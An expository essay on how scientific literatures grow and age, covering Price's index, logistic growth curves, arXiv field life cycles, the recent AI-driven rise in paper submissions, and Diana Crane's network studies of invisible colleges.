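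Data from the two world wars support this reading. Scientists published much less during both, and the 1961 citations to papers from those years drop to about half the expected number before returning to the trend. Griffith (1988), in *Derek Price's Puzzles*, found the match almost too good. Griffith could not explain why the two dips were nearly identical when the wars were very different, or why the numbers recovered after each war to the level that Price's trend predicted without one.

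Papers less than 15 years old were cited more than the trend predicted. Those five years old received about four times as many citations each as old papers, and those two and a half years old about six times as many. Price called this the immediacy effect. He estimated that about 70 per cent of citations were a general draw on everything ever published, and that the other 30 per cent were an extra draw on recent work. His companion paper for historians of science, *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965), gave the extra draw a half-life of two or three years and linked clusters of about 100 authors at the research front to invisible colleges. Scholars still use the distinction between the two draws. *Citations* (2016), for instance, treats short-term citations as "currency at the research front" and long-term ones as something else.

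### How many papers make a front

Price estimated the size of a research front from the N-ray literature, which was small enough to study whole. Its 200 papers most heavily cited the 30 or 40 papers just before them, though the line he drew on his citation grid put the number at about 50. About half of all the references went to this strip, and the rest were scattered over the earlier papers. After every 30 or 40 papers, someone wrote a review that took the place of the papers behind the front.

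Price thought about half the references in science as a whole also went to the front, but this was partly a guess. If every paper divided its references in the same way, 30 per cent of them would go to recent work. If half of all papers ignored the front, the other half would have to give it 60 per cent of their references. He supposed the truth lay in between. Griffith pointed out that Price used the grid only once, on a literature about rays that did not exist, so the figure of 30 to 50 papers comes from that literature alone.

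The figure is also a number of papers, not years. If researchers always draw on the last 50 papers, an area that publishes 50 papers a year replaces its front every year, and one that publishes five a year replaces it every ten years. References in the slower area will then be about ten times as old, even though researchers in both areas go back the same number of papers.

### Price's Index

In 1970 Price proposed a simpler measure, now called Price's Index, which is the share of references that are at most five years old. Suppose a paper published in 1970 has ten references, dated 1969, 1969, 1968, 1967, 1966, 1965, 1962, 1958, 1950 and 1935. Six are at most five years old, so the index is 60 per cent. Egghe (1997), in *Price index and its relation to the mean and median reference age*, noticed that Price's wording leaves it unclear whether a paper exactly five years old counts. If it doesn't,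 the 1965 reference drops out and the index falls to 50 per cent.

Price calculated the index for 162 journals. Wouters (1999), in *The Citation Culture*, gives his main figures:

| Literature | Price's Index |
|---|---|
| A field that cites only its research front | 75–80% |
| Physics and biochemistry | 60–70% |
| Social sciences | about 42% |
| A field with no preference for recent work | 22–39% |
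| Humanities | 10–30% |

This order matched what people "intuit as hard science, soft science, and nonscience", which Price considered perhaps his most important finding. Many humanities journals fall below the range that indicates no preference for recent work, as one would expect of scholars who study old texts.

The boundaries between the groups are fragile. College & Research Libraries News' *Using citation analysis to analyze library and information science journal characteristics* describes a test using Price's cut-offs, under which a hard science has more than 42 per cent of its references in the recent period. The test covered 34,157 references from 20 journals, including a magazine about children's books, and classed the literature as a hard science. It classed the literature as "medium" only after adding two of Price's other standards, the number of references per article and the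 share of references that went to journals.

Wouters tried the index on *Scientometrics*, the main journal of the field that Price helped to found, using all 779 items published there from 1978 to 1992. He first pooled each year's references, as Price had done, and got an average of 41.7 per cent. He then calculated the index for each article separately and averaged the results, which gave 47.8 per cent. The two methods therefore put the journal on opposite sides of the line for a hard science. The index did not rise over the period. Citations also fell off so gradually with age that Wouters saw no clear immediacy effect, which means that by Price's test the field had no well-defined research front.

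Egghe showed that the index adds little to a simpler measure, the median age of the references. If the number of references falls by a constant percentage with each year of age, the index is 1 − 0.5^(6/m), where m is the median age in years. A median of six years gives 50 per cent and a median of eight gives 41 per cent. Real reference lists are less regular, and when Egghe plotted 367 articles from an information science journal, the points scattered around a falling curve.

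### Correcting for growth

A research area's references can be recent because its researchers work quickly and need the newest results, because the area is growing and so most of the papers available to cite are new, or because its researchers neglect older work that is still useful. Only the first case resembles the research front in Price's theory.

Growth is the easiest to deal with. Suppose that researchers choose their references at random from everything published in their area. If the literature doubles every T years, the share published in the last five years is 1 − 2^(−5/T), and this is the index to expect without any preference for recent work:

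| Literature doubles every | Expected index |
|---|---|
| 14 years | 22% |
| 7 years | 39% |
| 5 years | 50% |
| 3 years | 69% |
| 2 years | 82% |

The top two rows reproduce Price's range of 22 to 39 per cent. Physics and biochemistry were far above it, so if their literatures doubled every 7 to 14 years, they cited recent work more than growth alone would explain. But a new area that doubles every three years would match them even if its members did not prefer new work to old. A raw index is therefore least useful for new, fast-growing areas, where sociologists would most like to use it because the theory predicts invisible colleges there.

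Griffith corrected for growth by working with citations per available paper. In his data from the 1970s and 1980s, total citations to papers between about 5 and 50 years old fell by about 10 per cent with each additional year of age, and he attributed about half of the fall to growth. If the literature grows by exactly 5 per cent a year, there are 1/1.05, or 0.952, times as many papers one year older, and together they receive 0.90 times as many citations. Each paper therefore receives 0.90/0.952, or 0.945, times as many, a fall of about 5.5 per cent a year. At these rates, total citations halve in less than seven years of age and citations per paper halve in about twelve.

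Griffith found that citations to papers more than 50 years old fall by 5 per cent a year, with about four points of the fall due to growth of the literature. The remaining point contradicts Price's strong belief that old papers stop ageing. The difference is small, and Griffith admitted that Price, who had died by then, would have contested it. Griffith also doubted that immediacy is a permanent feature of science. Physicists in the 1920s cited papers from 1905 and 1910 at a steady rate throughout the decade, though they quickly dropped newer ones, and he suggested that scientific knowledge began to age rapidly only in that decade. The N-ray papers had a research front two decades earlier, but that literature was too short-lived to show how physicists treated work ten or twenty years old.

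Neither correction can distinguish progress from neglect. A chemist may leave out a ten-year-old paper because someone has found a better method, because the result is now so familiar that nobody cites it, or because she has never come across it. Citations per paper fall the same way in all three cases, so telling them apart requires reading the papers.

### References have been getting older

Many people expected that references would get younger as science sped up. Since the mid-1960s they have mostly got older, as Larivière, Archambault and Gingras found in *Long term variations in the aging of scientific literature*, a study of references made between 1900 and 2004. Zhang and Glänzel (2017), in *A citation-based cross-disciplinary study on literature aging*, compared about 750,000 papers from 1992 with 1.7 million from 2014. The median age of the references rose from six years to eight,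 and Price's Index fell in 14 of 15 fields. These are some of their figures:

| Field | 1992 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Biosciences | 44.2% | 33.6% |
| Physics | 42.2% | 34.7% |
| Engineering | 39.0% | 33.6% |
| Economic and political social sciences | 37.4% | 24.6% |
| Chemistry | 35.2% | 35.7% |
| Mathematics | 28.9% | 24.4% |

Immediacy persisted in 2014. The number of papers in the database was doubling about every 18 years, which alone would give an index of 17 per cent, and every field was above that. Longer reference lists also explain part of the fall in the index, since the average list grew from 21 items to 37. If physics papers had lists of average length, each cited about nine recent papers in 1992 and nearly thirteen in 2014. Physicists were probably using more new work than before, while their citations to older work increased even more.

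One explanation for the rising age of citations is that old papers became easier to find. A team at Google Scholar reported that 21 per cent of citations in 2013 went to articles at least 15 years old, a share that had risen by 30 per cent since 1990. The librarian Gary Price (2014) summarized the study in *More Research from Google Scholar Team*. The rise was twice as large between 2002 and 2013 as between 1990 and 2001, which fits the spread of online search. But references had started to get older decades before most researchers searched the literature online. Another study, which Gary Price (2015) reported in *New Research Article Cited Half Life of the Journal Literature*, also concluded that technology was not the whole cause, and suggested that funders had moved from fundamental to incremental and applied research. Slower growth would also make references older, because recent papers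 would make up a smaller share of the literature. Derek Price thought that science in the most developed countries had been falling behind its old growth rate since about 1950.

Chemistry is an exception to the trend toward citing older work. Its authors cited slightly younger work in 2014 than in 1992, and the citations its journals received also shifted toward younger papers. Citations to engineering journals shifted the same way, although engineers' own reference lists have got older.

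### When growth favours old papers

Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2024), in *The Gerontocratization of Science*, argue that fast growth helps keep old papers among the most cited. They collected 16 sets of papers from 1980 to 2019, on subjects from criminology to molecular physics. For each year they defined the elite as the most-cited papers that together received 80 per cent of the citations. The elite shrank relative to the other papers, and its average age rose by almost five years. The list of the 50 most-cited papers also changed less and less from year to year. Cryptography, computer architecture and speech recognition, the three computing subjects in the sample, followed the same pattern.

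Some of the rise in age would be automatic if the 1980 limit also applied to the papers being cited, because a paper cited in 1985 could then be at most five years old. The growing stability of the top 50 could have a similar cause, since few papers would be eligible for the list at first, and all of them would be new.

To test whether growth could be responsible, Houssard and colleagues built a two-urn model related to Price's model of cumulative advantage. One urn holds cited papers, with a ball for each citation, and the other holds uncited papers from the last two years. Each reference comes from the first urn with a probability of 80 per cent and otherwise from the second. The number of new papers grows exponentially, and the simulation stops at 50,000 papers. With faster growth, citations became more unequal and the top of the ranking more stable.

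In the model, one reference in five goes to an uncited paper, however many uncited papers there are. When their number grows quickly, each has less chance of a first citation, and those that get one still have to compete with papers that already have hundreds. This result depends on the assumption that the other 80 per cent of references always go to already-cited papers. In the real data that share rose gradually, which is a change in researchers' habits or tools and not in growth. Houssard and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much of the trend growth explains.

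Growth affects citation ages in opposite ways. It fills the literature with recent papers, which lowers the average age of references, but also makes it harder for any one new paper to displace the classics. A fast-growing area can therefore have a high Price's Index while its leading papers hardly change.

### References from the same year

Even after a correction for growth, a strong preference for recent work does not show that researchers know each other, since anyone who reads the journals promptly will cite new papers. References to papers from the same year are better evidence, because a paper usually takes months to reach print, and an author who cites one from the same year has often seen it before publication. Zhang and Glänzel also included references to unpublished papers in this group.

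Zhang and Glänzel found that the share of same-year references fell between 1992 and 2014 in 48 of the 65 subfields they studied. One would not expect this decline if early access had spread widely, but reference lists also grew longer, which would have lowered the share even if researchers had cited as many same-year papers as before. In particle physics and astronomy, where researchers rely heavily on online preprint archives, references became more polarized between new and old. Zhang and Glänzel did not think their data could show how much the archives contributed to this change.

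## The logistic curve and whether literatures follow it

The S-shaped curve that Price expected science to follow is called a logistic curve. It starts out almost exponential, slows at its midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. Crane applied it to research areas and explained it by contagion, with ideas passing from person to person. The curve comes from one equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the number of papers so far and t is the time in years, so dN/dt is the number of papers added per year. The growth rate the literature would have with unlimited room is r. On its own, the term rN would give exponential growth, because twice as many papers would lead to twice as many new ones. K is the ceiling on the number of papers, and the bracket is the share of that ceiling still unfilled, which falls from close to 1 when the literature is small to zero at the ceiling.

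Yearly growth is proportional to N(K − N), the number of papers already written times the number still to come. These two numbers always add up to K, so their product is largest when they are equal. Growth is therefore fastest at the inflection point, N = K/2, where the literature gains rK/4 papers a year.

To get the curve itself, consider the ratio N/(K − N). The equation makes this ratio grow exponentially at the rate r, with no slowdown at all. If the literature starts with N₀ papers, solving for N gives

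N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀) e^(−rt))

Suppose an area starts with 10 papers and has a growth rate of 0.5 a year and a limit of 1,000 papers. At first it grows by about 65 per cent a year, because growth at a rate of 0.5 compounds continuously. It has about 110 papers after five years, 600 after ten and 948 after fifteen. The inflection point comes after 9.2 years, when the area is adding 125 papers a year.

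### Guessing the ceiling early

Now raise the ceiling to 10,000 papers, or remove it, and leave everything else alone:

| Year | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 110 | 120 | 122 |
| 10 | 600 | 1,293 | 1,484 |
| 15 | 948 | 6,441 | 18,080 |
| 20 | 996 | 9,566 | 220,265 |

After five years, ceilings that differ tenfold have produced literatures that differ by ten papers. A bibliographer could easily miss that many.

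In practice the problem is harder, because r isn't known in advance either. A curve with a ceiling of 10,000 and a growth rate of 0.481 stays within two papers of the first one for all five years, so even perfect data from those years would fit both almost equally well. Yet by year ten the first curve reaches 600 papers and the second about 1,090.

The ceiling of a logistic curve becomes clear only once growth has slowed, and even then the slowdown may be temporary. A curve fitted in 1918 or 1944, when war had reduced publishing, could have put the ceiling for scientific literature far too low.

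### Price's forecast

Price nevertheless made a forecast for the whole of science. He thought science had doubled roughly every 15 years, which amounts to tenfold growth in 50 years and 100,000-fold growth in 250. Pendlebury, in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, quotes his remark that another hundredfold growth would give "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog". At the old pace, that would have taken only about another century. Price also believed that the cost of science rises with the square of the number of scientists, so ten times as many scientists would cost a hundred times as much, and money would run out before people did. He thought that countries that had started later, such as Japan, could keep growing quickly for longer.

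This is a good argument that a ceiling exists, but it doesn't establish how high the ceiling is or when the literature will reach it. Growth has not slowed yet. Publications grew by about 4 per cent a year for more than a century and have grown by about 5 per cent a year since 1950, according to *Is disruption decreasing, or is it accelerating?* (2023). Houssard and colleagues also found exponential growth in the separate disciplines they studied.

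The most direct test is *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020), which combined four databases, one of them going back to the 1660s. Publications grew by an average of 4.1 per cent a year up to 2018, doubling every 17.3 years. The paper compared an exponential curve with a logistic one, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters, with lower scores being better. The exponential curve scored better for all publications, at 2,019 against 2,206, but the logistic was slightly better for the physical and technical sciences, at 3,331 against 3,346.

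Neither curve fit nearly as well as a model that let the growth rate change at several dates. With five periods, each growing exponentially at its own rate, the score for all publications fell to −550. Bornmann and colleagues connect the periods to events such as industrialization and the Second World War. If they are right, the growth rate of science has depended more on outside conditions than on how close science was to a fixed limit.

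The evidence against the logistic curve is weaker than the scores suggest. A logistic curve with a high enough ceiling is practically exponential, so if the ceiling is free to vary, the logistic should never fit much worse than the exponential. Bornmann and colleagues list the same number of parameters for both models, which suggests that they did not leave the ceiling entirely free. Their result is evidence against a ceiling near the present size of science, but not against one a hundred times higher, which would have had no detectable effect on data up to 2018. They also did not test a series of S-curves, each starting as the last one flattened, because they thought it implausible.

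### Totals and yearly counts

Bornmann and colleagues fitted their curves to the cumulative number of papers, while others use the number published each year. A ceiling in the cumulative total means people have stopped publishing in the area, but an area whose yearly output has reached a ceiling may stay busy for decades.

A cumulative total of papers can never fall, and it flattens whenever new papers arrive more slowly. Suppose an area publishes 10, 20, 40, 80, 80, 40, 20 and 10 papers in eight successive years. Its cumulative totals are 10, 30, 70, 150, 230, 270, 290 and 300, which form an S-shaped curve. Any burst of interest that fades will produce a curve like this, whatever caused the burst.

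Totals also make changes in yearly output harder to see. If an area with 2,000 papers publishes 50 in a year instead of the expected 100, its yearly output has halved, but its total is 2,050 instead of 2,100, a difference of about 2 per cent that is hard to see on a graph. Totals are also slow to show a slowdown in science as a whole. If yearly output grew by 4 per cent a year for a long time and then stopped growing, the total would still be rising by about 2.9 per cent a year a decade later. Both counts rise at the same rate under steady exponential growth, so the choice between them matters only when growth changes, which is what anyone looking for a ceiling wants to detect.

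### The rise and fall of 66 fields

The largest test on separate fields uses yearly counts, in a modified form. For *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2021), Singh, Barme and colleagues collected about 1.46 million papers posted up to 2018 on arXiv, a preprint archive that opened in 1991 and covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science. They defined a field as the papers sharing one of arXiv's 175 subject tags, which authors choose for their own papers.

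They kept fields that had at least ten years of activity and a single peak, which had to fall at least three years from either end of the data. This left 72 fields. They fitted each with a Gumbel curve, a lopsided hump that rises quickly and falls slowly. It has two parameters, α for the date of the peak and β for the width of the hump, and in terms of them the curve is

G(t) = (1/β) e^(−(t−α)/β) e^(−e^(−(t−α)/β))

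A Gumbel curve fitted 66 of the 72 fields acceptably. When Singh and colleagues measured time from each field's peak, in units of its width, the fields fell along a single curve. A logistic curve would have given a symmetrical hump, with half its area before the peak, but a Gumbel curve has only about 37 per cent of its area there, so a field spends longer fading than rising.

The fields also changed as they aged. The average number of authors per paper rose from two in the earliest stage to 4.5 in the last. Early papers combined more distant subjects, and citations per paper were highest before the peak. This resembles the first step of the theory, in which a new idea draws in people from elsewhere, although Singh and colleagues had no data on whether these people knew each other.

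These curves, however, show a field's share of all the papers on arXiv in a given year. Singh and colleagues used shares because arXiv was doubling every six years, which would have obscured other trends. A field that publishes 1,000 of arXiv's 10,000 papers in one year and 1,400 of its 20,000 papers six years later has grown by 40 per cent, but their graph would show it declining because its share has fallen from 10 to 7 per cent.

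Long after the peak, a field's share of arXiv papers shrinks at a rate of 1/β a year, while arXiv grows at a rate of about 0.116 a year. If β is 5 years, the field's number of papers peaks about four years after its share does. If β is more than about 8.7 years, its number of papers never falls. Some of the fields that Singh and colleagues describe as decaying may therefore have produced more papers every year.

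Shares also depend on who uses arXiv. Physicists adopted it first, so the share of high-energy physics would have dropped as mathematicians and computer scientists joined, even if physicists had carried on as before. The selection also removed every field with several peaks or none, so the success rate of 66 out of 72 applies only to fields that had already risen and fallen once. The 66 are 38 per cent of the original 175. Many of the tags, such as combinatorics or materials science, also cover far more people than the few hundred in the kind of research area Price and Crane had in mind.

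### Straight lines and borders

Crane's own curves immediately drew similar doubts. Chubin quotes the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, who reviewed her book and found the theory "too simple". Hagstrom thought that straight lines or exponential curves fitted most of her graphs of publications and authors just as well as logistic ones. The objection is serious because the three shapes imply different kinds of growth. A straight line means the same number of papers appears every year, which requires no contagion. An exponential curve allows for contagion but shows no sign of a ceiling. Over a short period, with a few dozen papers a year and ordinary fluctuations, all three can pass close to the same points.

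Nigel Gilbert and Steve Woolgar raised a different objection in 1974, which Chubin also reports. A research area has no natural boundary, so the shape of its curve depends on where the person counting draws the line. Suppose that the papers on some subject double every five years, from 50 a year to 100, 200 and 400. Some authors adopt a new name for their work, and it appears on 0, 10, 80 and 280 of those papers. A search for the old name alone finds 50, 90, 120 and 120 papers, suggesting that the area has reached its ceiling, while a search for both names finds no slowdown.

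Neither is wrong, because whether the renamed work belongs to the same area is a matter of judgement. A sensible precaution is to count with both a narrow and a wide boundary and see whether the curve keeps its shape. Chubin points out that the boundary also affects who seems important, because a few authors who keep publishing inside it will look central and everyone else marginal. The size of the core and the shape of the growth curve can therefore depend on the same arbitrary choice.

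### Papers and knowledge

Even a perfect count of papers would not measure what scientists know. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, tried to measure knowledge separately, using 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020. Their index treats each paper as a belief and each citation as a line of descent between beliefs, and measures how much more orderly the network is than the same papers would be without this structure. The number of papers grew exponentially, but the index grew almost linearly, both overall and within separate disciplines. About 9 per cent of the papers accounted for about 91 per cent of the index.

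If the number of papers doubles every 15 years and knowledge grows by the same amount each year, the average paper adds half as much as it did 15 years earlier. Kang and colleagues also found dates at which the index began to grow at a different rate, often near a major breakthrough, but the number of papers did not change noticeably at those dates. In the theory of invisible colleges, a striking result attracts recruits, so a breakthrough should bring a burst of papers. However, a burst in one small area might not show in the count for a whole discipline.

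An obvious weakness of the index is that it comes entirely from citations. The N-ray papers cited one another in an orderly way, so they too would have added to it. Kang and colleagues admit that the index is new and not widely accepted. They also offer evidence from 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960, in which the time from conjecture to proof showed no significant trend. That sample is small and leaves out every conjecture that was still open. Their claim that knowledge grows linearly is therefore much less secure than the simpler point that papers and knowledge can grow at different rates.

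### Papers that AI tools help to write

Price's ceiling came from limits on people and money, and it applied to papers because a scientist could write only so many. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as ChatGPT that generate text, have weakened this link between papers and effort.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how LLMs affect individual researchers' output. They ran a detector over the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints and counted each author as an LLM adopter from their first flagged abstract. Compared with similar authors with no flagged abstracts, adopters then posted 36 per cent more papers on arXiv, 53 per cent more on the biology archive bioRxiv and 60 per cent more on the social science archive SSRN. Kusumegi and colleagues cautioned that they had not established cause and effect.

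In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) point out a serious flaw in the method. The months before an author's first flag contain, by definition, no flagged papers. Months with few papers are more likely to meet that condition, so the method underestimates the author's earlier output. In their simplest model, if a useless detector flagged 30 per cent of papers at random, output in the month before the first flag would average only 70 per cent of the author's usual level. Output would then seem to rise by 43 per cent afterwards, even though the author's usual output had not changed.

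Renault and colleagues confirmed this on real arXiv data. Flagging any abstract that contained "data", "paper" or "find" produced as large a rise as the LLM detector did, and random flags produced a rise almost as large. The detector also produced a smaller rise in a period before ChatGPT existed. LLMs may still affect output, but this method would have shown an effect even if they didn't.

Simple totals avoid this problem, and they have risen sharply. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, doubling in a little under eight years. Submissions nearly doubled again in the next two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). She writes that AI tools are helping to drive the increase and that archives are seeing many more submissions per author. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter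 to two papers a month, but it still received a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A single month is little evidence of how many it would have received without the limit.

Theoretical computer science is a cleaner case, because its submissions had been flat. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 papers in each of 2025 and 2026. For 2027 its organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more if they did nothing, and they limited each author to five submissions. The public list of STOC submissions has 1,665 papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* blames AI tools, which make it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose from 12,000 to 20,000 to 60,000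 in three years, but machine learning was already growing fast.

Not all the extra papers are padding. The STOC committee expects many mediocre submissions but accepts that some make real progress. Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's limit, argues that work done with AI is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. The content of papers has changed less than their number. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends in vocabulary, structure and range of topics continued after 2022, but their data stop before most of the 2026 surge.

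Growth curves fitted to paper counts can mislead because the number of papers depends on both the number of authors and how many papers each one writes. Suppose an area has levelled off with 50 authors who each write two papers a year. If AI tools let them write four, output doubles from 100 to 200 papers a year and the area seems to be growing again, although nobody has joined. A logistic curve fitted through the jump would put the ceiling too high and the inflection point too late.

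Counting authors instead of papers removes only part of this distortion. The STOC committee also worries about submissions from people who do not know the field or its standards. These people would add names to an author count without having any contact with the researchers already in the field.

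## Crane's studies of rural sociology and finite groups

A list of authors does not show which of them know each other, so Diana Crane wrote to authors in two research areas with almost nothing in common and asked them. One area was a branch of rural sociology that studied how farmers take up new practices, for example why one farmer plants hybrid maize years before the neighbours do. The other was the theory of finite groups, in algebra. A finite group is a finite collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the eight turns and flips that leave a square looking the same. Mathematicians in this area try to find out which finite groups can exist.

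The rural sociologists were an apt choice because they studied how new ideas spread from person to person. They had helped develop much the same theory that Crane used to study them.

Crane started with each area's publications and listed their authors, which gave 221 rural sociologists and 102 mathematicians, according to Harvey's (2012) entry *Invisible college* in Quality Research International's glossary. This was the only practical way to find all the members of a research area, because they live far apart, most publish only a paper or two in it, and nobody formally joins or leaves. But the method excludes people who shaped the area without publishing in it.

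### The questionnaire

Crane published the rural sociology results first, in a 1969 article in the *American Sociological Review*, "Social Structure in a Group of Scientists". She had mailed the authors a questionnaire about several kinds of tie: whom they discussed their research with informally, whom they had written papers with, who had supervised their theses and who had influenced their choice of problems. She then sorted the authors by how much they had published in the area and whether they were still working in it. The Science and Society Blog's *Diana Crane* (2011) gives the numbers:

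| Group | Papers in the area | Still working in it | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| High producers | More than 10 | Yes | 8 |
| Medium producers | 4 to 10 | Yes | 11 |
| Aspirants | Fewer than 4 | Yes | 33 |
| Defectors | 4 to 10 | No | 9 |
| Transients | Fewer than 4 | No | 86 |

These groups add up to 147 people, two-thirds of the 221 authors, so they are apparently the ones who replied. The missing third could bias the results in either direction. People who did not reply could not name anybody, which breaks any chain of contacts running through them and makes the area look less connected than it was. But people who feel part of an area are probably more willing to reply, which would make it look more connected.

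Papers in the area were distributed among authors much as Lotka's law predicts. Under the law, 83 per cent of authors should have fewer than four papers, 11 per cent should have four to ten, and 6 per cent should have more. Crane found 81, 14 and 5 per cent.

Productive authors were also more likely to stay. All eight authors with more than ten papers were still working in the area, but 9 of the 20 with four to ten papers had left, as had 86 of the 119 with fewer than four. Part of this is automatic, since people who leave early have less time to write. Overall, nearly two-thirds of the authors had left, the same pattern of a small core and many short-term participants that Price and Beaver found among the biochemists.

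### Eight people in the middle

Crane found the indirect ties using a method devised by the sociologist James Coleman. It starts with a square table with a row and a column for every author. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if author i named author j, and 0 if not. Multiplying the table by itself as a matrix gives the number of two-step chains from i to j, because it counts the people whom i named and who named j. Each further multiplication by the original table counts chains one step longer.

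Suppose that Ann, Ben and Carl each name Dora, and that Dora and Eve name each other. Five people make 20 possible ties, counting each direction separately. Five of these, or 25 per cent, exist as direct ties. Ann, Ben and Carl can also reach Eve through Dora, so including indirect ties raises the figure to 8 of 20, or 40 per cent. Without Dora, no ties are left. If the direction of a tie doesn't matter, everyone can reach everyone else directly or through Dora, and the figure is 100 per cent. The one-way figure suits influence, since Dora may never have heard of Ann, while the two-way figure suits news because it can travel along a friendship in both directions.

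Crane found that members of the other groups often named the high producers, who had supervised many of those members' theses and written papers with many of them. A less productive author with a tie to even one high producer was therefore part of a large network of communication and influence. High and medium producers also had more ties within their own groups than the aspirants had to one another.

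The mathematicians followed the same pattern. Crane concluded in her 1972 book that a few scientists in each area played a very important part in recruiting and influencing the rest. She described an invisible college as a network of productive scientists that connects separate groups of collaborators. *Scale-free identity* (2024) calls this a hierarchy of networks, with the groups of collaborators on the lower level and the communication between their leaders on the higher one. A student could therefore hear about another group's work without knowing anybody there, as long as the two supervisors talked.

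A large connected network is unsurprising in itself. If 147 people had an average of three two-way ties each, assigned at random, about 94 per cent of them would belong to a single network, and removing eight people at random would hardly change that. Crane's important finding is that the connections depended heavily on a few particular people.

High producers were central partly because they wrote so much. Someone with twelve papers has had many more chances to gain co-authors than someone with one, and a senior professor has more former students than a beginner. High producers would therefore be central in co-authorship and teacher-student ties even if they never talked to anybody else about research. The answers to the questions about informal discussion are therefore the best evidence for a college, though critics have since objected that much of what Crane measured was formal. Influence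 on the choice of a problem is weaker evidence, because a scientist can find a problem in a stranger's paper.

The core researchers in rural sociology also had an official place to meet, a subcommittee on the diffusion of farm practices. It was part of a regional committee of rural sociologists sponsored by the universities and the Farm Foundation in Chicago. The third bulletin in the subcommittee's series, by Coughenour, Bohlen and colleagues, has chapters by researchers at four universities. One of them was Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) became the standard book on the subject. Crane compared the researchers she studied to one of Kadushin's social circles, and Chubin notes that such circles tend to form around some other structure. The subcommittee could well have been that structure, in which case some of the contact Crane measured came from a sponsor's decision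 to pay for meetings.

### Ties to outsiders

Rural sociologists named people who had never published in the area slightly more often than people who had, by 51 to 49. They could still have preferred their own area, because there were thousands of other sociologists to choose from and only about 220 authors on Crane's list. Outsiders were also less likely than insiders to receive more than two mentions, and only one received more than ten, so no group of outsiders could have had as much influence on the area as its own leaders.

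High producers had close ties both to each other and to outsiders. Crane thought that leaders like these brought in ideas from other areas, and that an area needed such ideas to keep producing new work. She contrasted invisible colleges with "schools", which she compared to religious sects. Her example was the followers of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained behaviour by its rewards and punishments. Members of a school accept their leader's ideas uncritically and, if they start their own journal, can avoid referees from elsewhere.

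The survey supports the first half of this argument, that rural sociologists had plenty of outside contacts, but it can't show that those contacts improved anyone's research. The area is also harder to treat as a unit if half of the people who matter to a researcher's work are outside it, because the boundary around the 221 authors is then partly a product of the bibliography.

### The first 5 per cent

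Crane also published a study in French under the name Crane-Hervé. *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques* (Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer, 1969) covered every publication over 25 years in one problem area of sociology. It followed the variables that researchers used, which in research on farming would be such things as a farmer's schooling or the size of the farm. About a third of the innovations appeared when only 5 per cent of the area's authors had published in it, or about 11 people if the area had the same 221 authors.

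The most widely used innovations seemed to spread through personal influence, in a steadily growing network of adopters, and only if they were associated with highly visible scientists in the area. In the last ten years researchers produced and accepted fewer innovations, which Crane took as some evidence of growing resistance to new ideas. She suggested that spread through personal influence could explain why the numbers of papers and authors follow a logistic curve.

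This is her best evidence about change over time, but the early burst may be less remarkable than it seems. If an innovation is a variable that nobody in the area has used before, the first study to measure schooling, age, income and farm size contributes four innovations, while the hundredth study contributes one only if it measures something the earlier studies did not. Early authors would have a large share of the innovations even if they were no more inventive than later ones.

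Acceptance may also have declined partly because later variables had less time to gain users. A variable introduced in the third year had 22 years to gain them, and one introduced in the 22nd year had three. To show that resistance had increased, one would have to compare how many users each variable gained in, say, its first three years.

### Four stages

In *Invisible Colleges*, Crane combined these results with Price's curve and Kuhn's account of paradigms. The review of her book in *Physics Today* (1973) sets out the model, which has four stages:

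| Stage | Publications | State of ideas | Social organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few | A paradigm appears | Little or none |
| 2 | Take off | Researchers work within the paradigm and solve its problems | Groups of collaborators, then an invisible college |
| 3 | Crest | Major problems are solved and anomalies appear | Narrower specialization, more controversy |
| 4 | Flatten out | Exhaustion and crisis | Members leave |

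The column on ideas comes mostly from Kuhn, with one large change. In Kuhn's account a crisis can end in a new paradigm, but in Crane's model researchers may instead leave for areas with better problems.

The column on social organization describes how researchers are connected in the first two stages but what they do in the last two, so it does not show whether the college then splits, shrinks or carries on with fewer followers. Coser (1975), in *Two Methods in Search of a Substance*, adds that the researchers who remain in the later stages work on ever narrower questions, often with highly refined methods.

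Lewis Coser, then president of the American Sociological Association, used the stages of the three-year-old model to argue that American sociology was showing signs of crisis and fatigue. He acknowledged that Crane's findings were about small research areas and that it would be wrong to apply them to the whole of sociology, but asked permission to do so roughly anyway.

### From the data to the stages

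Crane's surveys showed that each area had a productive core, and the French study showed that new ideas came early and became rarer later. Crane thought her graphs of papers and authors looked like logistic curves. Kuhn's theory linked these findings.

Crane observed each area's ties only once, so her surveys cannot establish the order of events. If she had found a close core in one area and bitter quarrels in the other, a core that later breaks up would explain both, but so would a permanent difference between algebraists and sociologists. The "little or no" organization of the first stage is an inference, because nobody surveyed the first eleven or so rural sociologists while they were the only ones in the area.

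Besides his doubts about the curves, Warren Hagstrom raised two difficulties in his review. One concerned Crane's claim that networks are necessary for growth, which she based on the finding that areas whose members have few personal ties grow linearly instead of exponentially. Hagstrom replied that weakly organized areas might be very young or very old, or might not have found a secure place in their disciplines. If an area had few ties because of its age, the lack of ties would not explain why it had failed to grow.

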